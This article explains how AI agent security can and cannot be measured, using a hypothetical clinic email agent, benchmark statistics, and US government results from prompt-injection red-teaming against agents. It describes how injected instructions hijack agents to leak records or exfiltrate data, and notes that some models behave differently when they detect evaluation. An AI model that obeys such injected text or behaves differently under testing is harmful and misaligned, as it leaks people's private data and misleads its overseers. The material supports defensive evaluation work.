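# Can the security of AI agent systems be proved or measured with mathematical guarantees?

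## What a security guarantee for AI agents must state

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can read data, call tools and act on the results with little or no human oversight. People use agents to browse the web, operate computers and handle email, often with access to private files. Mistakes by an agent and attacks on it can therefore both lead to unwanted actions, such as a payment or a sent message. Developers mostly test agents' security by attacking them and counting how often the attacks succeed. In some older branches of engineering, buyers can also get a proof that a program never does a certain thing, or a numerical limit on how often a part fails. Experts disagree about whether agents can come with similar guarantees, and the answer depends largely on what such a guarantee would have to state.

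### An email assistant and a second agent

A dental clinic might use an agent to answer its email. The agent has three tools, for reading incoming messages, looking up patients' records and sending replies. A patient writes to ask when her next appointment is. The harness, the software around the model (sometimes called the scaffold), puts her message into the model's input alongside the clinic's standing instructions. The model outputs a request to look up her record. The harness runs the lookup and adds the record to the input, the model outputs a reply, and the harness sends it. The harness also holds the agent's memory and permissions, so it determines which tools the agent has and whose records the lookup will return. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 274 papers, divides this loop into eight stages, from parsing the request to checking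 the draft before it is sent, though simple agents skip some of them.

The clinic's instructions, the patient's message and the record all reach the model as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which sentences the model should obey. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if the user had given them. For example, a stranger might ask the clinic about its opening hours and, in the same message, ask the assistant for somebody else's record. If the model complies, the harness runs the lookup and sends the reply exactly as it does for a real patient.

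Now the clinic adds a second agent, which keeps the calendar and sends appointment confirmations. The assistant delegates to it by writing a short note. Two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another make up a multi-agent system. An injected instruction can now reach the scheduling agent inside a note from the assistant. Private data can also leak through the note without an attacker. For example, the assistant mentions a root canal so that the scheduler books a long slot, and the scheduler copies the note into a confirmation that goes to the patient's employer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, advise organisations to test for behaviour that emerges between agents even when each agent has passed its own evaluation.

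### The attacker and the attack count

Whether the assistant is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model states what the attacker controls, sees and wants; Shahriar and colleagues also include the system's trust assumptions. The clinic's attacker can write to the public address, sees the replies and wants another patient's record, but cannot log in as a member of staff. This is black-box access, in which the attacker only sends inputs and observes outputs. Gray-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the standing instructions or the list of tools, and white-box access includes the model's internal parameters. For an agent, the threat model must also state whether the attacker can write to its memory, control one of its tools, publish a page that it will retrieve, or send messages on the channel between agents. A result about an attacker who only sends email gives the clinic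 no assurance against one who has taken over the calendar service. The attacker with black-box access still deserves attention first, because most of the attacks in the survey succeed with that access.

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a system fail, by hand or with automated tools. The clinic's red team might write 500 hostile messages and count the leaks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it means little until somebody has defined the attempt and the goal. The clinic has to decide, for example, whether a reply confirming that a person is a patient counts as a leak, and whether an attempt is one message or a conversation of ten. Suppose that each message succeeds with probability 10% and that the messages are independent, meaning that, given that rate, the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Then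 the chance of at least one success in ten messages is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The clinic could honestly publish an attack success rate of 10% per message or 65% per conversation.

Published numbers have this problem too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) charts how often prompt injection succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, based on the developers' own reports. The rate fell over that period but remained relatively high. These figures can't be compared with a per-attempt rate without converting one into the other, and the conversion above works only if the attempts are independent. They are not independent when the attacker learns from each reply.

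### Provable, repeatable, defensible

A demand for mathematical rigour can mean three different things, and a claim can meet one of them while failing the others.

A security claim is provable if it follows logically from stated premises. Suppose the clinic adds a rule to the harness: once a conversation has opened a patient's record, the harness sends that conversation's messages only to that patient's registered address. (A reference monitor is trusted software, like this harness, that every tool call passes through and that can refuse any call.) Suppose also that the model can obtain private information only through the lookup tool, that the harness clears the model's input and memory between conversations, and that nothing leaves except through the send tool. If a message contains information from Ms B's record, the model must have looked it up in the same conversation, so the harness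 can send the message only to Ms B's registered address. The proof doesn't depend on the wording of the incoming email, so it covers every email anyone could write.

The guarantee also stops applying when a premise is false. The note to the scheduling agent is a second way for information to leave the conversation, and the scheduler can write to anybody because it has opened no record. The theorem is still true after the clinic installs the scheduler, but it no longer describes the clinic's system. This problem is harder for proofs about the model itself than for proofs about a rule in the harness. Bengio and colleagues write in the safety report that proofs about the model assume that the testing context matches the deployment context, that nobody has tried them against many types of adversary, and that they do not currently scale to large models. The Singapore Consensus likewise treats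 numerical limits on bad behaviour, like those industry standards require for jet engines and nuclear reactors, as a research goal not yet practical for frontier systems.

A result is repeatable if another team that runs the same procedure gets the same result within a stated error. If the assistant leaks on 4% of a fixed kind of test message, a team that runs 500 independent trials should expect about 20 leaks, but one team could count 15 and another 25 by chance. A team that counted 80 would almost certainly have run a different procedure, even if its report described the same one. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, calls for evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the task, how the testers drew out the behaviour, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to the risk. Red teaming is hard to repeat. The safety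 report cites research that questions whether it produces reliable and reproducible results, and notes that the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

A claim is mathematically defensible if it follows from the data by valid inference. A clinic that tries 500 times to make its assistant leak and finds no leak can defend the claim "We found no leak in 500 attempts", but not "The assistant does not leak". Repeatability is a separate property. A test can give identical results every time and still support no conclusion beyond those results, and a valid inference can rest on data that nobody will collect again because the developer has replaced the model.

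### The five parts of a guarantee

A checkable guarantee has five parts: the system, the property, the attacker (the threat model), the operating conditions and the strength of the claim. The four parts other than the threat model are easy to leave vague.

The system is the model together with its harness, its tools and every agent it delegates to, all in named versions. Naming the model alone is not enough because, as Shahriar and colleagues conclude, a base model's safety training does not fully carry over once the model has tools and memory. The security property is a precise statement of what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated probability, so "the assistant protects privacy" is too vague. The operating conditions are everything about normal use that the claim relies on. They have become harder to specify because, as the Singapore Consensus notes, some frontier models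 can now recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so whether the model is being tested may itself be a relevant condition.

For the clinic, a complete guarantee might read as follows.

> The system consists of the email assistant and the scheduling agent, with their models, prompts, tools and harness as they were on 1 September. No email or sequence of emails to the public address causes either agent to send information from a patient's record to any address except that patient's registered one. The attacker may write any text and read every reply, but cannot log in as staff, alter records or change the software. The guarantee applies while the clinic installs no updates and staff open all attachments themselves. It holds with certainty if the agents obtain records only through the lookup tool, the harness clears the agents' inputs and memory between conversations,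 data leaves the system only through the send tool, and every note between the agents carries the sending restriction.

This guarantee for a dental practice is detailed but still narrow. If the agent doesn't reply to a question about Ms B but replies politely to one about an invented name, an attacker learns that Ms B is a patient. The property still holds, because no information from her record left in a message. A proof settles only whether the system meets its specification, which engineers call verification, and not whether the specification meets the need, which they call validation.

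### Three strengths of claim

The last part, the strength of the claim, is where the most confusion arises. Compare three things that the clinic might say about leaks:

- no input causes a leak;
- at most 1% of inputs drawn from a given distribution cause one;
- no leak was found in 500 attempts.

Let L(x) be the probability that message x causes a leak. This can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. The universal claim is that L(x) = 0 for every message x the attacker can send. The 1% claim is that the average of L(x), over messages drawn from a distribution D, is at most 0.01. The test record shows only that 500 particular runs ended without a leak. If the universal claim is true, then the 1% claim is true for every D, and any 500 runs will end without a leak. But neither the 1% claim, even for every D, nor 500 runs without a leak would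 imply the universal claim.

Start with the 1% claim, and let D be the clinic's mail from last spring, nearly all of it from honest patients. Suppose that the assistant leaks whenever a message contains some odd turn of phrase that appears in one message in 10,000. The leak rate under D is 0.01%, far inside the limit. An attacker who discovers the phrase does not draw from D. He sends that message every time and succeeds every time. Even a leak rate of exactly zero under D would leave open what happens on messages to which D gives no probability. This is where security differs from ordinary reliability, in which failures arrive by chance and an average is often what the customer needs. (Nor is 1% small. At a thousand messages a day it permits ten leaks a day.)

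The test record does not establish the 1% claim either. The red team may have written all 500 messages in English, while a third of the clinic's patients write in Polish and the assistant leaks on one Polish message in ten. The leak rate under D would then be above 3%, even though the test found no leaks. Drawing the 500 messages independently from D removes that problem, but the assistant could still pass by luck. An assistant that leaks on 1.2% of messages would get through 500 such draws without a leak with probability 0.988⁵⁰⁰, or about once in 400 tries. Because such luck is rare, the test can support a confidence bound, which is a limit computed from a sample by a method that errs with at most a stated frequency. But the bound applies to D, has an error rate, and requires random draws, which a red team hunting for weaknesses does not make.

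A clean record does not prove the universal claim. Dijkstra (1970) made this point about ordinary software in *Notes on Structured Programming*, remarking that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is slightly overstated because, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains, Dijkstra himself allowed that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying all of them. The clinic cannot do this because there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of just 1,000 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces. The model's output also varies from run to run, so a single clean run does not prove that the same message will always produce a clean result.

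Testing can refute a universal security claim, since one leaked record disproves it, and red teams are effective at finding such cases. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues says a key advantage of red teams over fixed benchmarks is that they can adapt to the system and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition that found over 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 production AI systems. However, the safety report warns that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team fails to find them, because bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. The Singapore Consensus adds that red teaming is especially difficult with several agents, whose joint failures tend to appear unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. It also notes that the worst behaviour found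 in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. If a clinic's red team finds nothing in 500 attempts, that lower bound remains at zero, the same as before testing.

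## A benchmark with no failures and what it proves

Suppose a developer gives a model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used public set AdvBench, and the model refuses all of them. To work out what this perfect result proves, assume for now that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that the model fails on each draw with the same unknown probability p. These assumptions rarely hold in full for real benchmarks, but they make the arithmetic exact and make it easier to see later how dropping them weakens the conclusion.

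### The highest failure rate that a clean result allows

If the failure rate is p, the chance that all n prompts pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 520 prompts this is about 0.5% when p is 1 in 100, and 59% when p is 1 in 1,000. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% and hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1%. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

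> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no failures in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. Zero failures is the simplest case of a method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 that works for any number of failures. The upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of a result at least as good as the one observed. A single failure in 520 prompts would raise the bound to 0.91%.

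There is also a shortcut that needs no calculator. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, for drug trials in which no patient had suffered a side effect. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, which is near enough. (A developer who prints a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper end and gets 0.71% from the same data, so a report should state which kind of bound it contains.)

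A failure rate of 0.57% would mean 57 failures per 10,000 exposures, where an exposure is one input of the kind tested. The dental clinic's system receives a thousand messages a day, so it would leak information nearly six times a day at that rate. A model with this rate would also have a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 520 prompts, so the developer can't promise a second clean run on the basis of the first.

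The 95% describes how often the method errs, not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 990 fail 1% of the time and ten never fail. About five of the 990 will pass the test by luck, along with all ten that never fail. A third of the models that pass then have failure rates above the bound, even though only one in 190 of the bad models passed. A similar problem arises when a developer tests many versions and publishes the result for the one that had no failures.

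### How far a clean result should move a belief

A safety team often wants to know whether a new model is better than some worrying alternative, and an upper bound does not answer that directly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio instead, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, written at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty, and a reader can check most of the numbers with a calculator.

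Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model fails at rate p with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For a clean result on n prompts the ratio is

> Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose someone thinks the two rates are equally likely and then sees no failures in 520 prompts. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, Λ is 0.07, and the probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to 7%. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. If the worse rate is 1 in 10,000, the probability hardly changes. A result with no failures is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because that result is likely at either rate.

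Turning the formula round gives the number of clean prompts that a developer needs. These are Kaur's figures, with the harm rate under suspicion at the top of each column:

| What the developer wants from a clean result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the worse rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
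| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The choice of row depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should wait until the odds have fallen by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts for a harm that might occur once in 100 prompts, and 92,097 for one that might occur once in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could afford, and concludes that no affordable benchmark can even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. For those harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

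Comparing a failure rate with half that rate makes benchmarks look weaker than they are for some purposes, because telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 is difficult with any method. A value of Λ near 1 means only that the test cannot distinguish these two rates. The same 520 prompts without a failure would nearly rule out a failure rate of 5%, since a model with that rate would pass all of them about three times in a trillion.

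Kaur also concludes that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, but this needs qualification. At a suspected rate of 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. However, a model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. Under Kaur's formulas, a clean result outweighs a failure that is evidence for the suspected rate only when that rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

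Kaur then applies the arithmetic to eight public test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of them exceed the 299 prompts that the second row of the table gives for a failure rate of 1 in 100, so a model that fails that often would rarely pass them without a failure. None has the 2,995 prompts needed for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If a new version halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time, and a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to detect it 80% of the time.

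This audit covers only the sizes of the suites. Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of running the suites on a model. The suites also measure different things. SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions, and the 250 prompts that Kaur counts for XSTest are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. A clean result on XSTest would give the clinic an upper bound on the rate of needless refusals, but no information about leaks.

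Calculating even the simple upper bound requires the number of failures and the number of trials. Kaur looked for both in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models, and found exact figures for only one measure of harm across all nine. None of the developers reported how strongly the outcomes of related prompts depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the newest document dates from May 2025, so developers may have improved their reporting since. Reporting the failures and trials would take little extra work, because developers already have both numbers when they finish a test.

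### Ten prompts from one template

Benchmark authors tend to write a modest number of templates and then vary each of them. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too, and the second refusal adds little information. Survey statisticians met this problem long ago when they interviewed several people from the same household. They correct for it with the design effect,

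> 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template. At ρ = 0 the prompts behave as if they were unrelated, and at ρ = 1 all the prompts from a template pass or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, the effective sample size is 274, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is 153, and the bound is about 1.9%. If the ten prompts from a template always pass or fail together, the effective sample size is 52 and the bound is 5.6%.

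Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent trials is only a rough method and recommends the beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. For ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial bound is about 0.8%, compared with 1.1% from the rough method. Both are higher than the bound for independent trials, but a developer who publishes an adjusted figure has to say which method produced it. If every prompt passes, the data contain no information about ρ because the outcomes don't vary. The developer must then estimate ρ from another AI model that sometimes fails, or assume an upper limit for it.

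Repeated sampling creates the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users experience the rate per response, and Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been anywhere from four to 20 bad responses. The card does not give the number, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

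### When real messages differ from the test

As with the clinic's untested Polish messages, even a perfectly independent sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. Suppose the clinic's assistant leaks a record whenever it is asked to forward something, and that one test prompt in 200 asks for this, compared with one real message in five. Its failure rate on the test distribution is 0.5%, which is below the bound, and it will pass all 520 prompts about 7% of the time. In the clinic it leaks on 20% of messages. The real failure rate can be arbitrarily close to 100% if the risky request is rarer in the test and more common in real use.

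The test can still bound the real failure rate if we assume a limit on how much real messages differ from test messages. If no kind of message is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the real failure rate is at most ten times the test rate, and the bound becomes 5.7%. A developer could defend this assumption for honest patients by sampling last month's mail, but it does not hold for an attacker, who chooses his own messages.

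To see how closely benchmarks match real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is unsurprising, since most people aren't asking for anything harmful. Kaur says the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could settle that question.

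Agents add another difference between test and use, because the harmful outcome may take many steps. Testers often can't wait for an agent to complete a long dangerous task, so they divide it into milestones, start the agent just before each one and see whether it passes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record with no successes proves about an agent that can keep trying. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, the record is still compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, or about one chance in 17,000 of passing all four in a row.

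If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it can make 169 attempts at individual milestones before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is ten attempts. An agent with a saved file or persistent memory may be closer to the second case. The same forty failures can therefore support a weak claim or almost none, depending on how much progress the agent keeps. Both limits assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the testers' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it.

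### Collecting evidence after release

The failure rate can also change after the test if the developer replaces the model, an administrator edits the prompt or attackers learn what works. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, points out that a threshold calibrated for one model certifies nothing about its replacement. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a test certificate alone cannot bound what an attacker with continuing access does after the test. One response is to keep counting failures for as long as the system runs.

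*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of agents, describes a team that watches a dashboard and ships when the number looks good enough. This obvious approach invalidates the bound from the start of this section, which holds only for one look at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose the clinic's assistant leaks on 1% of messages, and the clinic wants to see 299 clean messages in a row, which would put its bound just under 1%. Any particular run of 299 has a 5% chance of being clean. But if the clinic edits the prompt after every leak, without changing the leak rate, and restarts the count, it will eventually get 299 clean messages in a row, after about 1,900 messages on average. Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1940s, and in 1954 Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

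Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, survey methods that remain valid however often people look and whenever they stop. The idea is to bet against a hypothesis and treat the winnings as evidence. Say that the clinic starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the hypothesis that its assistant leaks on at least 1% of messages. After every clean message it multiplies its money by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. After every leak it halves its money. If the leak rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

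> 0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1,

so the bet is fair, and if the rate is higher the clinic loses money on average. The multipliers are likelihood ratios for a rate of 0.5% against a rate of 1%. After a clean run, the clinic's fortune is therefore Kaur's Λ turned upside down.

A gambler who plays only fair or losing games, and who can't go into debt, will probably never get rich. Ville made this precise in 1939. If M₀ = 1 is the starting money and Mₜ is the money after t bets, then

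> P(Mₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 5% if the hypothesis is true. The clinic can therefore check its balance every evening and reject the hypothesis on the day it reaches £20, without raising the chance of a false rejection above 5%. It can also run the same kind of bet against every possible leak rate and keep the rates it has not yet rejected. These rates form a confidence sequence, a range that covers the true rate at all times simultaneously with 95% probability.

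With this freedom, the clinic needs 595 clean messages to reach £20, compared with 299 for the fixed test, and each leak sets it back by about 138 clean messages. It could reach £20 in 299 by staking everything on every message, but then the first leak would leave it with nothing, and no later evidence could count. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". The ordinary zero-failure test is exactly this bet, so it can't provide any further evidence after a failure.

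The messages don't have to be independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* explains that the hypothesis restricts only the chance of failure on each occasion, given everything that happened before. When the clinic reaches £20, it can reject only the hypothesis that the leak rate was 1% or more throughout. The rate might still have been 0.1% all spring and 5% since Monday.

For monitoring, it is therefore more useful to bet on leaks. The clinic tests the hypothesis that the leak rate never exceeds 0.5%, doubling its money after each leak and losing about 0.5% of it after each clean message. An alarm goes off if the money reaches £20, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system is at most 5%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* uses a hypothesis of this form to cover every configuration that the operators deploy, including replacement models. An alarm now means that the rate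 exceeded the limit at some point, which is what the clinic wants to know. However, if the true rate is 1% from the start, the alarm will take about 1,500 messages on average, by which time about 15 patients' records will have leaked. The clinic must also detect the leaks, because a missed leak counts as a clean message and makes an alarm less likely.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same inequality to testing before release, when testers keep finding new ways for a system to fail. It bounds the probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed, so testers can stop when the bound is low enough, without setting the number of tests in advance.

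### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers who built software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced a more extreme form of this problem. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

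Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which gives a probability for the system's future instead of a bound on a rate. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

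> t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand without one, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first. Applied to prompts, the same formula gives the developer in our example an even chance of 520 more clean results and about a 1 in 20 chance of no failures in the next 10,000 exposures. An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason rather than the test.

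Engineers tried to get around the limit by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for six programs. For one of them, the extrapolation predicted that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program must itself run for a long time without failure. Developers who retrain a model after each red-team exercise have the same problem, because the old test results are for the model as it was before retraining.

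Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Similarly, a developer who puts three filters in front of an agent cannot multiply their failure rates without evidence that they fail independently. For very low rates, getting that evidence takes as long as testing the whole system.

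Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs the million years of testing, but a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Language models are closer to the second case. If one prompt takes ten seconds, a hundred copies of a model could answer the 299,572 prompts in Kaur's table in less than nine hours. Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials is therefore an assumption about budgets, and some developers could afford more. Writing 300,000 prompts that are independent and resemble real use is much harder than running them.

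Littlewood and Strigini described a similar shift in conventional software when they returned to their argument eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They denied having set a fixed numerical limit and wrote that what testing can establish depends on the system and the available evidence. They observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt now concerned the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. For a language model, the oracle is often another language model. If it misses a random half of all leaks, finding none in 520 prompts is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.1%, instead of 0.57%. If it always misses one kind of leak, even 300,000 prompts with no detected leaks put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

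## A government hijacking test, run again

Government laboratories run real tests like the clinic's imaginary one with 500 hostile messages. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published one that shows unusually clearly how much the result depends on the procedure. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff measured how often prompt injection could hijack agents running on the same model and got 11%, 57%, 80% or 81%, depending on which attacks they used, which harmful tasks they counted and how many times they tried.

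### From 11% to 81%

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. Each test scenario combines an ordinary user request with a malicious task that an attacker has hidden in the data. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants the agent to send calendar entries to an outside address.

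After the agent finishes, a program inspects the environment to see whether the calendar entries were sent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this avoids using a language model as judge, which can be unreliable. The check works for harms that leave a trace in the environment, such as a payment or a sent message. AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

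The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, while the 2026 paper reports more than 900 combinations. A result on AgentDojo therefore needs a version number. The cases reuse the same user tasks and malicious tasks, so 629 cases provide less information than 629 independent trials would.

CAISI tested agents that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in October 2024. It was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The team developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks it had held back, so the results can't come from tuning an attack to the tasks used to score it. The strongest new attack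 succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they had not been designed for.

The model did not change between the two measurements. The 11% was a fair estimate of how often a known attack worked, but a buyer who read it as an upper limit on attackers' success rate would have been wrong by a factor of seven. Anthropic retired the model in October 2025, and neither figure can be applied to its successors.

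CAISI has published several agent-security results since. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, NIST reported that agents based on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading US models. The ratio ranks the models but doesn't show how secure any of them is, because it would be 12 whether the rates were 6% and 0.5% or 60% and 5%.

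CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people in a public competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but rarely the other way round. A tester who wants to estimate the worst case should therefore collect attacks that succeed against the most robust models.

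In a 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model, using four malicious tasks delivered by email, calendar event or document. It chose the best attack for each combination on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. Using separate sets keeps luck in choosing the attack from inflating its measured success rate. Suppose each of the 31 attacks has a true success rate of 10% and a tester tries each on 50 scenarios. By luck alone, the best of them will show a success rate of 20% or more about half the time. CAISI also reported standard errors. But attacks of this kind had succeeded 11% of the time in the earlier exercise, so the assessment is better for comparing models than for predicting what a determined attacker would do.

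### Twenty-five attempts

Most frameworks, AgentDojo included, give each attack one attempt. An attacker who can send email can usually send more than one. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the earlier conversion from single messages to whole conversations becomes

> P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attack independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39% over 100 attempts and over 99% over 1,000. An agent that resists 199 out of 200 attacks therefore offers little protection to a clinic whose address is public and whose attackers can retry for free.

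CAISI tested the effect of repetition by trying attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and sending a ransom demand. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula predicts practically 100%, because with p = 57%, the chance that all 25 attempts fail is less than one in a billion.

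The formula goes wrong because 57% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. To see how much this can matter, imagine two assistants that face the same 100 attacks. One is evenly weak and has a 10% chance of falling for any of them. The other is patchy: it always falls for ten of the attacks and never for the other 90. On one attempt each, both have an expected success rate of 10%. After 25 attempts per attack, about 93% of the attacks will have succeeded against the evenly weak assistant, and still only 10% against the patchy one. CAISI's agent was somewhere in between. (Four tasks with a 71% success rate and a fifth that never succeeds would give both 57% and 80%, though CAISI's own breakdown by task need not look like that.)

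Some developers now publish attack success rates after different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives results for a set of strong prompt injections from Gray Swan, a security company: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, and 99% after 100, which is far too high.

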